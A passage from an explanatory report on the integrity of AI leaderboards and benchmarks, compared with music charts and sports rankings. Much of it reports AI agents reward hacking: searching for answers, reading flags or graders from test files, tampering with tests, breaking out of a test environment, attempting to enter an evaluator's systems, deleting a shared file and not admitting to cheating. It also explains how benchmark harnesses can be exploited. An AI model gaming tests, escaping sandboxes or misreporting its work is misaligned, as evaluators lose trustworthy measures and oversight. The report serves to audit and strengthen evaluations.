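| Private testing inflates scores | A score from private testing stays "preliminary" until the released model has enough fresh votes | The rule gives no number of votes and doesn't require Arena to discard the old ones |
| The public gets a different model | A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the two models are identical | Arena may have trouble checking this for a closed model |
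| A model disappears after getting its score | The developer must keep it available for at least 30 days | The developer can withdraw it afterwards |
| Arena removes models silently | A public list records retired models | Arena still has wide discretion over which to retire |
| Some models appear too often | Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments | Arena doesn't publish the size of the adjustments |
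| Developers hide weak results | Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun | Developers can still test several private variants and withdraw any of them |

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena said it planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once. The rule on new votes that took effect in September 2025 covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

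Billboard has a similar rule for albums. It counts a download from an artist's store only once the buyer redeems it, and a physical copy only once it ships. Fresh votes could be a stronger safeguard because they measure the model again, while redemption only confirms an earlier purchase. But Billboard leaves the sale off the chart until then, whereas Arena publishes a preliminary score in the meantime. A developer can advertise that score in launch week, and few readers will check later whether fresh votes confirmed it.

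Hays and colleagues note that full protection against lucky private tests requires leaving out the earlier votes, which Arena can do. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, but doesn't give the reason.

The written confirmation would have made Meta's substitution much riskier, because Meta would have had to give Arena a false statement. Arena also removes a model if it finds that the released version differs from the one it tested. Outsiders caught Meta quickly because they could download Maverick and try it themselves. With a closed model, they can only compare its answers, which vary between attempts even when the model hasn't changed.

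Arena has not adopted the two strictest proposals from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every variant's score and to set a public limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time. Only 20% of battles must be between public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with the developers, so companies that test many variants can still collect more data. Willison's footnote, a milder remedy, would still allow private testing but let readers judge how much selection lay behind a score.

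Outsiders may now find it harder to check the ranking. In its earlier policy, Arena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but it now promises only "a fraction" of the data. The ranking software is public, so anyone can check the method, but a partial set of votes isn't enough to reproduce the whole ranking.

### Manipulated votes

Voters can also try to game the leaderboard. Huang et al. (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that an attacker could manipulate the ranking by voting consistently for or against a chosen model. They worked with Arena's developers on defences that, by their analysis, make such attacks substantially more expensive. Arena already had bot protection, a system for detecting malicious users and limits on how fast people could vote. It then began adding user logins and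 reCAPTCHA, a check like the one Billboard introduced for album downloads in 2025.

In September 2025 Arena also began discarding votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Like Clarivate's checks on journals, this filter can catch honest users with unusual habits and miss careful cheats. Arena doesn't state in its changelog how many votes the filter removes. Huang et al. showed that manipulation was possible, but didn't show that anyone had used it to promote a model.

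### Faults that Arena found itself

Arena's changelog also records faults in its own measurements. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through, and found two biases in the resulting votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, as it does for style.

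Arena's leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, had another fault. Its steerability score measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Since 30 September 2026, the score has counted every turn, including those the agent got right the first time. Arena said it would recalculate older scores by the new method, which would let people compare models scored before and after the change.

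A different change may weaken the protection that live voting provides. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives new models a score while human votes accumulate. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the scores come from reward models, which are AI systems trained on millions of votes to predict which answers people prefer. New models get scores sooner this way, but a reward model scores answers the same way until Arena retrains it, so it gives developers a steadier target to train for than a changing crowd of voters would.

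## Experiments on passing a test without doing the task

In older rankings, people do the gaming. Record labels buy their own records, journal editors ask for citations, and football federations skip friendlies. An AI model can also find a shortcut on its own during a test, without its developer intending it or even knowing. Older rankings have no equivalent, because something like a song can't act to raise its own rank.

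The problem became serious with agents. A model taking a multiple-choice exam can do little but answer the questions, while an agent can run programs, open files and often search the web. If its task is to fix a bug so that certain tests pass, it may instead find the published fix or tamper with the tests. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking or cheating.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an extreme case. AISI had accidentally set up a security task that was impossible to solve. The model under test wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt set off an alarm but did no damage, and AISI has since tightened its security. AISI calls this cheating without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

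### An agent built to cheat

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how high an automated agent could score on eight well-known agent benchmarks using only shortcuts. The agent didn't solve a single task. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 100% or very close to it on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer.

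A month later the team extended the work to ten benchmarks, and in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report near-perfect scores on nine. On the tenth, AgentBench, their exploit worked on only some of the tasks because the tasks differ so much from one another.

Agents could generally pass without doing the task because they had access to the answers or the grading. Some benchmarks left the answers in files the agent could open or on public web pages. Others graded the work in the same environment where the agent worked, or relied on output that the agent could alter. SWE-bench Verified has the last of these faults, because its harness accepts test results from an environment that the submitted patch can change. Billboard had a similar weakness when it relied on shop clerks' reports of what had sold.

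Wang and colleagues counted 219 faults. Most affected either a single task or a whole benchmark, and a few of the benchmark-wide faults were enough to produce the near-perfect scores. They recommend that benchmark maintainers keep the grader and the answers away from the agent, treat everything the agent produces as untrustworthy, give it only the access the task needs, and try to cheat on the benchmark themselves before releasing it. Their checklist for this has 30 yes-or-no questions.

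They also tested whether a second AI agent could repair the faults by writing patches. One round of patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but the first agent then found new ones, so the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, repeated rounds brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two of them, OSWorld and WebArena (a test of using websites). A share of zero means only that this particular attacker found no more exploits.

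The researchers made these repairs as a trial, so the results show what maintainers could fix, not what they have fixed in the public versions. SWE-bench Verified and the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after patching, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such designs need rebuilding. Maintainers who rebuild a benchmark will probably also have to accept a version break.

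The Berkeley study demonstrates a weakness but doesn't measure how much any published score depends on it, because the researchers built their agent to cheat, while ordinary developers' agents are supposed to do the task. In at least one real case, the developer of a model called IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' stored history. Without those answers it would have scored about 61%, or somewhat more if it could have solved some of those tasks without copying.

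### 22 models and 23 security puzzles

In July 2026, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode gave models an ordinary test to learn how often they cheat when nobody asks them to (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026). The test consisted of 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a set of past competition puzzles in which the contestant must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text, called the flag. The agents had a search tool, and solutions to many such puzzles are on the web.

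Each of 22 models attempted every task under three conditions: with no instruction about cheating, with an instruction not to look up the solution or read the flag from the test's own files, and with a sterner version that threatened automatic failure. That made 1,518 runs. The researchers audited the record of each one in four steps:

1. A language model read the record and judged the agent's actions.
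2. A program searched it for telltale signs, such as a web query naming the competition.
3. The language model looked again wherever the program had flagged something it had not.
4. A person settled the remaining disagreements and checked doubtful verdicts.

They left out one model's 23 runs under the milder instruction, because it had mostly quit without trying. The other 1,495 gave these results:

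| | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction with threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Tasks passed by any means | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Tasks passed with no sign of cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

All but one of the models cheated at least once when they had no instruction. But nobody had forbidden them to look anything up, and the drop in cheating after a few sentences of instruction suggests that many of them would have followed a rule if given one. This makes little difference to the ranking, because a downloaded answer is no evidence that a model can break into a system.

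Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating, and report that it inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. But this overstates how much the models depended on cheating. Told not to cheat, GPT-5.4 passed nine tasks cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20. In the first condition it was tied for second place by total passes and eighth by clean ones, and with the milder instruction it came first. A model that takes a shortcut may be perfectly able to do the task, so striking out its cheated passes can misplace it as badly as counting them. (Each model had only one try per task in each condition, so differences of four tasks or fewer may be luck.)

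The instructions greatly reduced web searches but not attempts to find the answer in the test's own files and settings. The number of runs with web searches fell from 161 to 25, while the number with attempts to use the files and settings rose from 15 to 20, and seven models that hadn't tried this before began to. Eight models still passed at least once by cheating when threatened with failure.

Other tests of whether instructions reduce cheating gave mixed results. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an experiment with coding tasks that were impossible to pass honestly, in which stricter wording cut cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of AI, includes a table in which cheating was more common (95% against 80%) when the instructions asked for only the methods the task's designer probably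 intended. A custodian should therefore test the wording of its instructions, and block the shortcut where it can.

### Why earlier audits found less

In late 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a much lower figure for the same benchmark. Hamin and Edelman, of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the center's logs from past tests and found successful cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified they found two kinds of cheating, one in 0.1% of logs and the other in 0.2%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on an internal test where some agents crashed the target server instead of breaking into it as intended.

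Part of the difference arises because NIST's percentage is a share of all runs, while Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes were 15.4% of the 506 runs without an instruction, which is still about fifty times NIST's rate.

The rest probably comes from several differences between the studies:

- NIST called its figures lower bounds, and reported a case only if its AI reviewers were fairly confident of it.
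- Dreadnode counted a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for that puzzle's solution, even if the search didn't help.
- Dreadnode's agents had a web search tool. In an example that NIST published, GPT-5 had to reach the web through a general programming tool.
- NIST's records included older models such as GPT-4o. It found only four cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, both from OpenAI.

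Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed. An audit at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere doesn't settle the matter, because it also looked only at successful runs. It found cheating in 16 of 464.

AISI's figures from July 2026 are closer to Dreadnode's. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) lists rates of attempted cheating for five models with 475 runs each, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's tasks came with rules, so they are most comparable to Dreadnode's two instructed conditions, where the rates were 18.6% and 8.5%. Results for individual models differ between the two tests, however. GPT-5.5 attempted to cheat slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 in AISI's test, but half as often in Dreadnode's test without an instruction.

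They do agree that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with a model's ability. NIST mentions contrary evidence from the impossible coding tasks, where more capable models generally cheated more.

### The December 2026 figures

In December 2026, news sites reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

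This test differs from the others in design. Its 25 scenarios are ordinary jobs, and Gray Swan keeps them private to keep them out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that they cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using. That is bad conduct, but it is different from finding the answer to a puzzle without solving it.

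| Test | Tasks | What it counts, as a share of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench | Success through cheating | 0.3% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 23 Cybench tasks, with web search | Any attempt to cheat | 33.0% with no instruction, 8.5% with the sternest |
| AISI | Security tasks with stated rules | Any attempt its monitor detected | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Gray Swan | 25 private scenarios of ordinary work | Runs in which the agent cheated | 0.8% to 62.8% |

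The fall from Dreadnode's 33% to Gray Swan's 0.8% doesn't measure progress, because the tasks, models and definitions all changed. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a new model whose report is dated November 2026, still cheated in 18.6% of runs. The gaps between companies on the same test are better evidence, and they are large enough to suggest that training can greatly reduce cheating.

METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, warns that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. InternetUA describes this as an attempt to find the test's answers, but METR, which published its own investigation in August, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

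### Reading the record of a run

To tell a cheated pass from an honest one, a custodian needs the record of the run, including the agent's messages and commands and the responses to them. A custodian with only the final score has the same problem as a chart compiler that receives only running totals of streams.

How it treats the cheated runs can matter more than anything else about the test. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same set of runs gave three answers:

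| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR normally counts these runs as failures, but considered none of the three figures reliable. Excluding the runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Dreadnode's results suggest that, when there is time, it is better to forbid or block the shortcut and run the task again.

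Reading the records is slow. Dreadnode's runs produced about 168,000 messages, so custodians need AI reviewers, but these miss some cheating. Dreadnode's reviewer overlooked signs of it in records longer than 100 messages, and the average record had 111. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared an AI reviewer with a check for suspiciously high scores. The reviewer found four cases and the score check found three, with two in common. If the two methods were independent, the usual estimate of the total would be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, so both missed about one case. The sample is tiny, but one method isn't enough, because each missed cases that the other caught.

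NIST found that its reviewers became more reliable when it gave them the intended solutions. Publishing those solutions would help models cheat, so NIST suggests that custodians share them only on request. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) needs no reviewer because it plants shortcuts and a program detects when an agent uses one, but this method can't count shortcuts that nobody planted.

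Asking the model whether it cheated is less useful. In AISI's experiments, models didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning either. AISI therefore has people read the records before it publishes any capability result.

Records also reveal scores that are too low. Grok 4.20, the model that Dreadnode left out, had ended 18 of its 23 tasks within six messages, and a pass count alone would have made it look incompetent. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, fixed several grading errors on one benchmark by scoring the work by hand, then declared the benchmark solved.

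Developers have been slower to check their own results. Kouremetis and colleagues looked at the published reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four had evaluated their models' security skills, but none of the four reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated runs from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores but didn't report the same check for its security scores.

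## Maintainers' audits of AI benchmarks

Reading the record of a run can show that a model passed a task without doing it. Maintainers also need to check the question, the tests and the answer key to see whether the task was fair. In 2026, such checks on three well-known benchmarks found faults in about a sixth of the questions on one and more than 40% on another.

### The 2024 screening of SWE-bench

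SWE-bench Verified began as a repair. Many of the 2,294 tasks in the original benchmark had tests that failed correct patches, or descriptions that left out something the tests required. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of these faults. In 2024 it worked with the benchmark's creators and 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, picked at random:

1. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled.
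2. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for how badly the description fell short, and again for how likely the tests were to fail a correct patch.
3. OpenAI dropped the task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported some other serious problem.
4. From the rest, it kept as many tasks as it could that would take a programmer more than an hour, and filled the remaining places at random to make 500.

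The third step removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI admitted that the rule was probably too strict, but it wanted to be confident in the tasks that remained. It also found that scores were higher on the new set even among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

### 82 flawed tasks out of 500

Eighteen months later, progress had slowed, and the top score had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

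| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the repair | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check for something the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks the engineers reviewed, not to the whole benchmark. They looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely. They didn't review the other 362, which may have faults too, but probably of a different kind. If o3 solves a task every time, the task's tests can hardly be too strict, though they may be too lax. An audit that starts from failures therefore finds the faults that make scores too low and misses those that make them too high.

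In one of the flawed tasks, from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so a patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails. In another, from SymPy, the human programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

So many flawed tasks got past three reviewers mainly because so many of the candidates were flawed. The 2024 screening removed 683 of every 1,000 candidates and kept 317. If 16.4% of the 317 were flawed, the reviewers missed about 52 flawed tasks. If all 683 removals were justified, that is only 52 of 735 flawed tasks, or 7%, but if some removals were mistaken, the share missed was larger. The 2026 reviewers also had an advantage, because o3's attempts had narrowed their search to suspicious tasks.

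If no model can pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score is 83.6%, and the leading models had almost reached it. Such tasks lower every model's score by the same amount, so they don't change the ranking unless some models pass them by reproducing memorized answers.

### Models that remembered the repair

OpenAI found the first signs of this in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them had tests that required a parameter, edit_only, that wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, a library for building websites, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score had gained in six months. Some of the passes may have been good guesses, though, and OpenAI gives no such count for other companies' models.

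It then built an automatic probe for memorized answers, and ran it on every task:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identification number, description, tests and human repair.
2. It questioned another model over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Sometimes it also supplied the opening words of the reply for the other model to continue.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much the reply revealed about the task that was new.
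4. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

The probe tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and all three could reproduce details of at least some tasks. Gemini received only an identification number and recited details of the description and the repair, down to the line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a hint about missing usernames and produced the exact repair, including a condition about missing passwords that wasn't in the hint. Claude's published example is weaker. Claude recited several lines of code and the comment above them, but the repair had deleted those lines, so they were part of the faulty code that the harness gives every model.

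Verbatim recall is strong evidence that a text was in the training data, but not that the developer put the benchmark there. The fixes are in these projects' public histories, so a model could learn them even if SWE-bench itself was not in its training data.

A model's ability to recite an answer also doesn't show how much memorization raised its score. The Django repair that GPT-5.2 recited is two lines long, and a good model could probably have written it unaided. Nor does failing to recite a text show that a model learned nothing useful from it. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvement in software development. That conclusion goes beyond its evidence, which shows that all three models had seen some of the answers and that this sometimes helped, but not that it accounted for most of the recent gains.

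The case for dropping SWE-bench Verified doesn't depend on that claim. The benchmark could no longer reliably separate the leading models, because only three points remained below the probable ceiling and a single model had six points' worth of suspicious passes.

### Five months with SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting its SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI with longer and more realistic tasks. The contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI warned that the benchmark wasn't perfect, and it hadn't yet audited the tests.

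According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI published an audit. An automatic filter first flagged suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before using the filter's analysis.

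| Stage | Tasks | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|
| The filter flagged | 286 | 39.1% |
| The agents and researcher judged broken | 200 | 27.4% |
| The engineers judged broken | 249 | 34.1% |

The true number could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. It could also be lower, because the engineers saw only suspicious tasks and may have called some sound ones broken. Mixing in some tasks that had passed the filter would have shown how readily they do this. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that let an incomplete repair pass, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

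These figures make the top score of 80.3% look odd. A model with that score has passed 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Lax tests can explain at most 69 of these. The engineers judged that the other 36 or more had overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions. Unless they were too severe, the model must have passed these tasks by guessing well, remembering the fix or finding a shortcut. Even by the agents' count, the model passed at least 56 broken tasks.

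OpenAI retracted its recommendation and advised developers to examine their results on Pro carefully. It now hopes that experienced programmers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. The tests in both benchmarks came from real projects, where programmers write tests to check one repair, not every possible one.

### The second version of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the maintainer checks the answer against a key. Most of the answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so a model is very unlikely to guess one correctly.

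Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records the following changes, released on 12 June 2026:

| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The audit led Epoch AI to correct or remove 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch had expected far fewer errors. In an early check, it had mathematicians review a random sample of problems a second time, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If 42% of the problems were faulty, the probability of finding no more than one faulty problem in a random sample of just 25 would be about 1 in 43,000. Either the second reviewers missed most of the errors or they used a narrower definition of an error. They could easily have missed some, since solving a single problem from scratch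 might have taken days.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch found faults in two problems while scoring GPT-5.2 Pro, which had deserved credit for both. Then, on 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right, but had people check them before it published new scores a month later.

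A bit of probability helps to explain why AI models are better at finding such errors now than they were a few years ago. Let *w* be the share of problems with a wrong key, and *p* the chance that a model solves a problem correctly. If a model never happens to match a wrong key, then

Pr(the key is wrong, given that the model disagrees with it) = *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*))

Suppose 40% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong. When a model that solves 5% of the problems disagrees with a key, the key is wrong 41% of the time, which is barely more often than for a problem picked at random. When a model that solves 90% disagrees, the key is wrong 87% of the time. Disagreements are therefore a good way for maintainers to find errors only when models have nearly mastered the benchmark, and by then much of its useful life is over.

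A maintainer that trusts model auditors too much may change a correct answer key to match a model's mistake. The human review is a safeguard against this. The results are also reassuring, because Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all the models while the ranking stayed similar, as one would expect if the errors had lowered all the models' scores by about the same amount. This fits Hardt's view that benchmarks are better at ordering models than at measuring them.

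However, errors sometimes change the ranking. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, warns that flawed benchmarks can promote weak models and penalize better ones. For example, if a grader rejects correct answers because of unexpected formatting, only the models that format answers that way lose points.

### A judge weaker than the contestants

A revision of Omni-MATH, a set of several thousand competition problems, shows that correcting the questions may not be enough. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) describes how researchers edited 14.6% of the problems, then tested five leading models on 4,181 that had exact answers. Two AI judges graded the models' responses: Omni-Judge, a specialized grader, and GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model.

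The choice of judge changed both the scores and the order of the models. People reviewed the judges' disagreements on sound questions and found that Omni-Judge had made an error in 96.4% of them. The judges also disagreed more often on harder problems. In *K-Bench*, by contrast, three AI judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. A custodian can check whether the choice of judge matters by running two judges and having people read only the disagreements, though this won't catch mistakes that both judges make.

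### Repairing a benchmark or dropping it

Epoch repaired its benchmark, while OpenAI gave up on two. Much of the difference is that a maintainer can correct a wrong answer key but can't remove answers that models have memorized. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's problems, so the corrected versions of the rest are still mostly unseen. SWE-bench's tasks and the code fixes that solve them are all on the web. OpenAI could have dropped the 82 flawed tasks and kept the other 418, but models would still have memorized some of the answers.

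SWE-Bench Pro looks easier to save. Its contamination seemed mild, and removing the 249 tasks that the engineers rejected would still leave 482, almost as many as SWE-bench Verified has. But OpenAI doesn't maintain Pro, so it could only withdraw its support. The leading model may also have passed nearly all of the sound tasks, in which case a cleaned version would have been too easy. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. Whether a benchmark is worth fixing depends on how much room for improvement its sound questions leave the best models.

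### How long the corrections took

The table compares these cases with earlier ones. The starting dates are approximate, and for the AI benchmarks they are the dates of OpenAI's or Epoch's own warnings.

| Ranking and fault | Publicly known by | Change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFA, friendlies that cost points | 2013 | June 2018 | About 5 years |
| Billboard, albums bundled with merchandise | 2019 | July 2020 | About a year |
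| FIDE, the 400-point rule | September 2025 | October 2025 | Weeks |
| SWE-bench Verified, contamination | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro, imperfections that OpenAI mentioned | February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 months |
| FrontierMath, errors in problems | November 2024 | June 2026 | 19 months |

OpenAI stopped supporting SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, whereas FIFA kept its old formula for 12 years. OpenAI had warned about contamination on the first day, and scores rose from 33.2% to 80.9% over those 18 months. Models improve so fast that even a correction after a year and a half may come too late to be of much use.

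The delays also had different causes. FIFA knew what was wrong and waited for a tournament to pass. With the AI benchmarks, someone first had to find the faulty questions, which takes a lot of skilled work. The 2024 screening of SWE-bench required about 5,100 individual reviews, the audit of SWE-bench Verified at least 828, and the engineers' part of the Pro audit 1,430. AI agents now reduce this work. OpenAI's agents and engineers found broadly the same types of fault in Pro, although the agents' review found fewer broken tasks.

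Outside auditors could shorten the delay further. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announces Benchmark Reviews, an Epoch project to audit AI benchmarks and provide a consistent source of information on their quality. It lists each reviewed benchmark as verified, flawed or lacking enough information.

### What a version break costs

A version break can undermine what people concluded from the old scores. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) estimated that existing models could solve less than 70% of Tiers 1–3, even with unlimited attempts. Of the remaining 30%, Epoch allowed 10% for errors and considered 20% probably out of reach. Across all the runs it had collected, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems (57%) at least once. Extra attempts helped less and less. A second run of GPT-5 added 5.4 points, while going from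 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. GPT-5 also made 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems and solved none.

The audit then found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, or 43%, the same as the share that no model had solved. The flawed problems aren't necessarily the unsolved ones, because a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a flawed question. But a hundred failures in a row are what a wrong answer key would produce, so errors in the benchmark may account for much of the models' apparent limit.

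In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems. Anyone who compares this with the 29% from GPT-5's best single run in October can't tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from a corrected answer key. Epoch reduced this problem by numbering the new version, dating and counting the changes, linking to the old version and publishing new scores for the models. Retesting the models also avoids the drawback of FIFA's switch to a new formula, which let teams keep the places they had gained by avoiding friendlies.

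The corrected Tier 4 may not stay useful for long, though. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on it, which leaves about five of the 41 private problems unsolved.

A maintainer who only removes questions from a benchmark can keep old scores comparable with new ones by recomputing them. Suppose model A passed 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including 20 of the 82 flawed ones, and model B passed 395, none of them flawed. On the remaining 418 tasks, A scores 90.9% and B scores 94.5%, so B takes the lead. Nobody has to run either model again, but the maintainer must publish the list of flawed tasks, and somebody must have kept each model's results for every task. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to have an audit trail that includes a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

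If the questions change, maintainers have to rerun the old models, which their developers may have withdrawn. The two versions can then be compared only through models that were run on both, and one such model isn't enough. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the screened subset. If an older model scored 8% on the original, its estimated score on the subset could be about 17%, because GPT-4o's score doubled, or about 25%, because GPT-4o's score rose by 17 percentage points. Several shared models of different strengths would help to show which estimate is better.

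Top scores on coding benchmarks since 2023 have included 1.96% on the original SWE-bench, 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Models have clearly improved a great deal, but these scores can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly in late 2025, just as the leading models approached the benchmark's probable ceiling.

FrontierMath Erdős, one of Epoch AI's newer benchmarks, changes constantly. It consists of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and three days. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the problems. Epoch points out that later models may learn published solutions in training. It therefore records whether each solution came from an official run, another Epoch attempt or someone else, so readers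 can see which problems are no longer a fair test for the next model.

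## Who owns and pays the custodian

Many custodians depend on the parties they rank, who may be their customers or funders, or sit on their boards. Epoch can correct FrontierMath's questions, but OpenAI owns 300 of them and has models competing on the benchmark.

A custodian has a conflict of interest if it, or whoever controls it, would gain from a particular result. Company filings and lists of directors can often establish this. A ranking is biased if it favours some contestants over others who are equally good. This is harder to prove, because it takes either a separate measure of quality or evidence that somebody altered the results. A custodian with a conflict can still publish an accurate ranking, and bias can also arise by accident where there is no conflict.

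### Selling to record labels and universities

Eldridge's *PME* lists Billboard and its data supplier, Luminate, as properties of a joint venture between Penske Media Corporation and the investment firm Eldridge. The venture also owns *Variety*, *Rolling Stone* and a producer of televised award shows. exchange4media's *Penske Media Corporation to acquire major Vox Media brands* reports that Penske is moving Billboard into a new subsidiary, in which Vox Media's shareholders will hold a minority stake.

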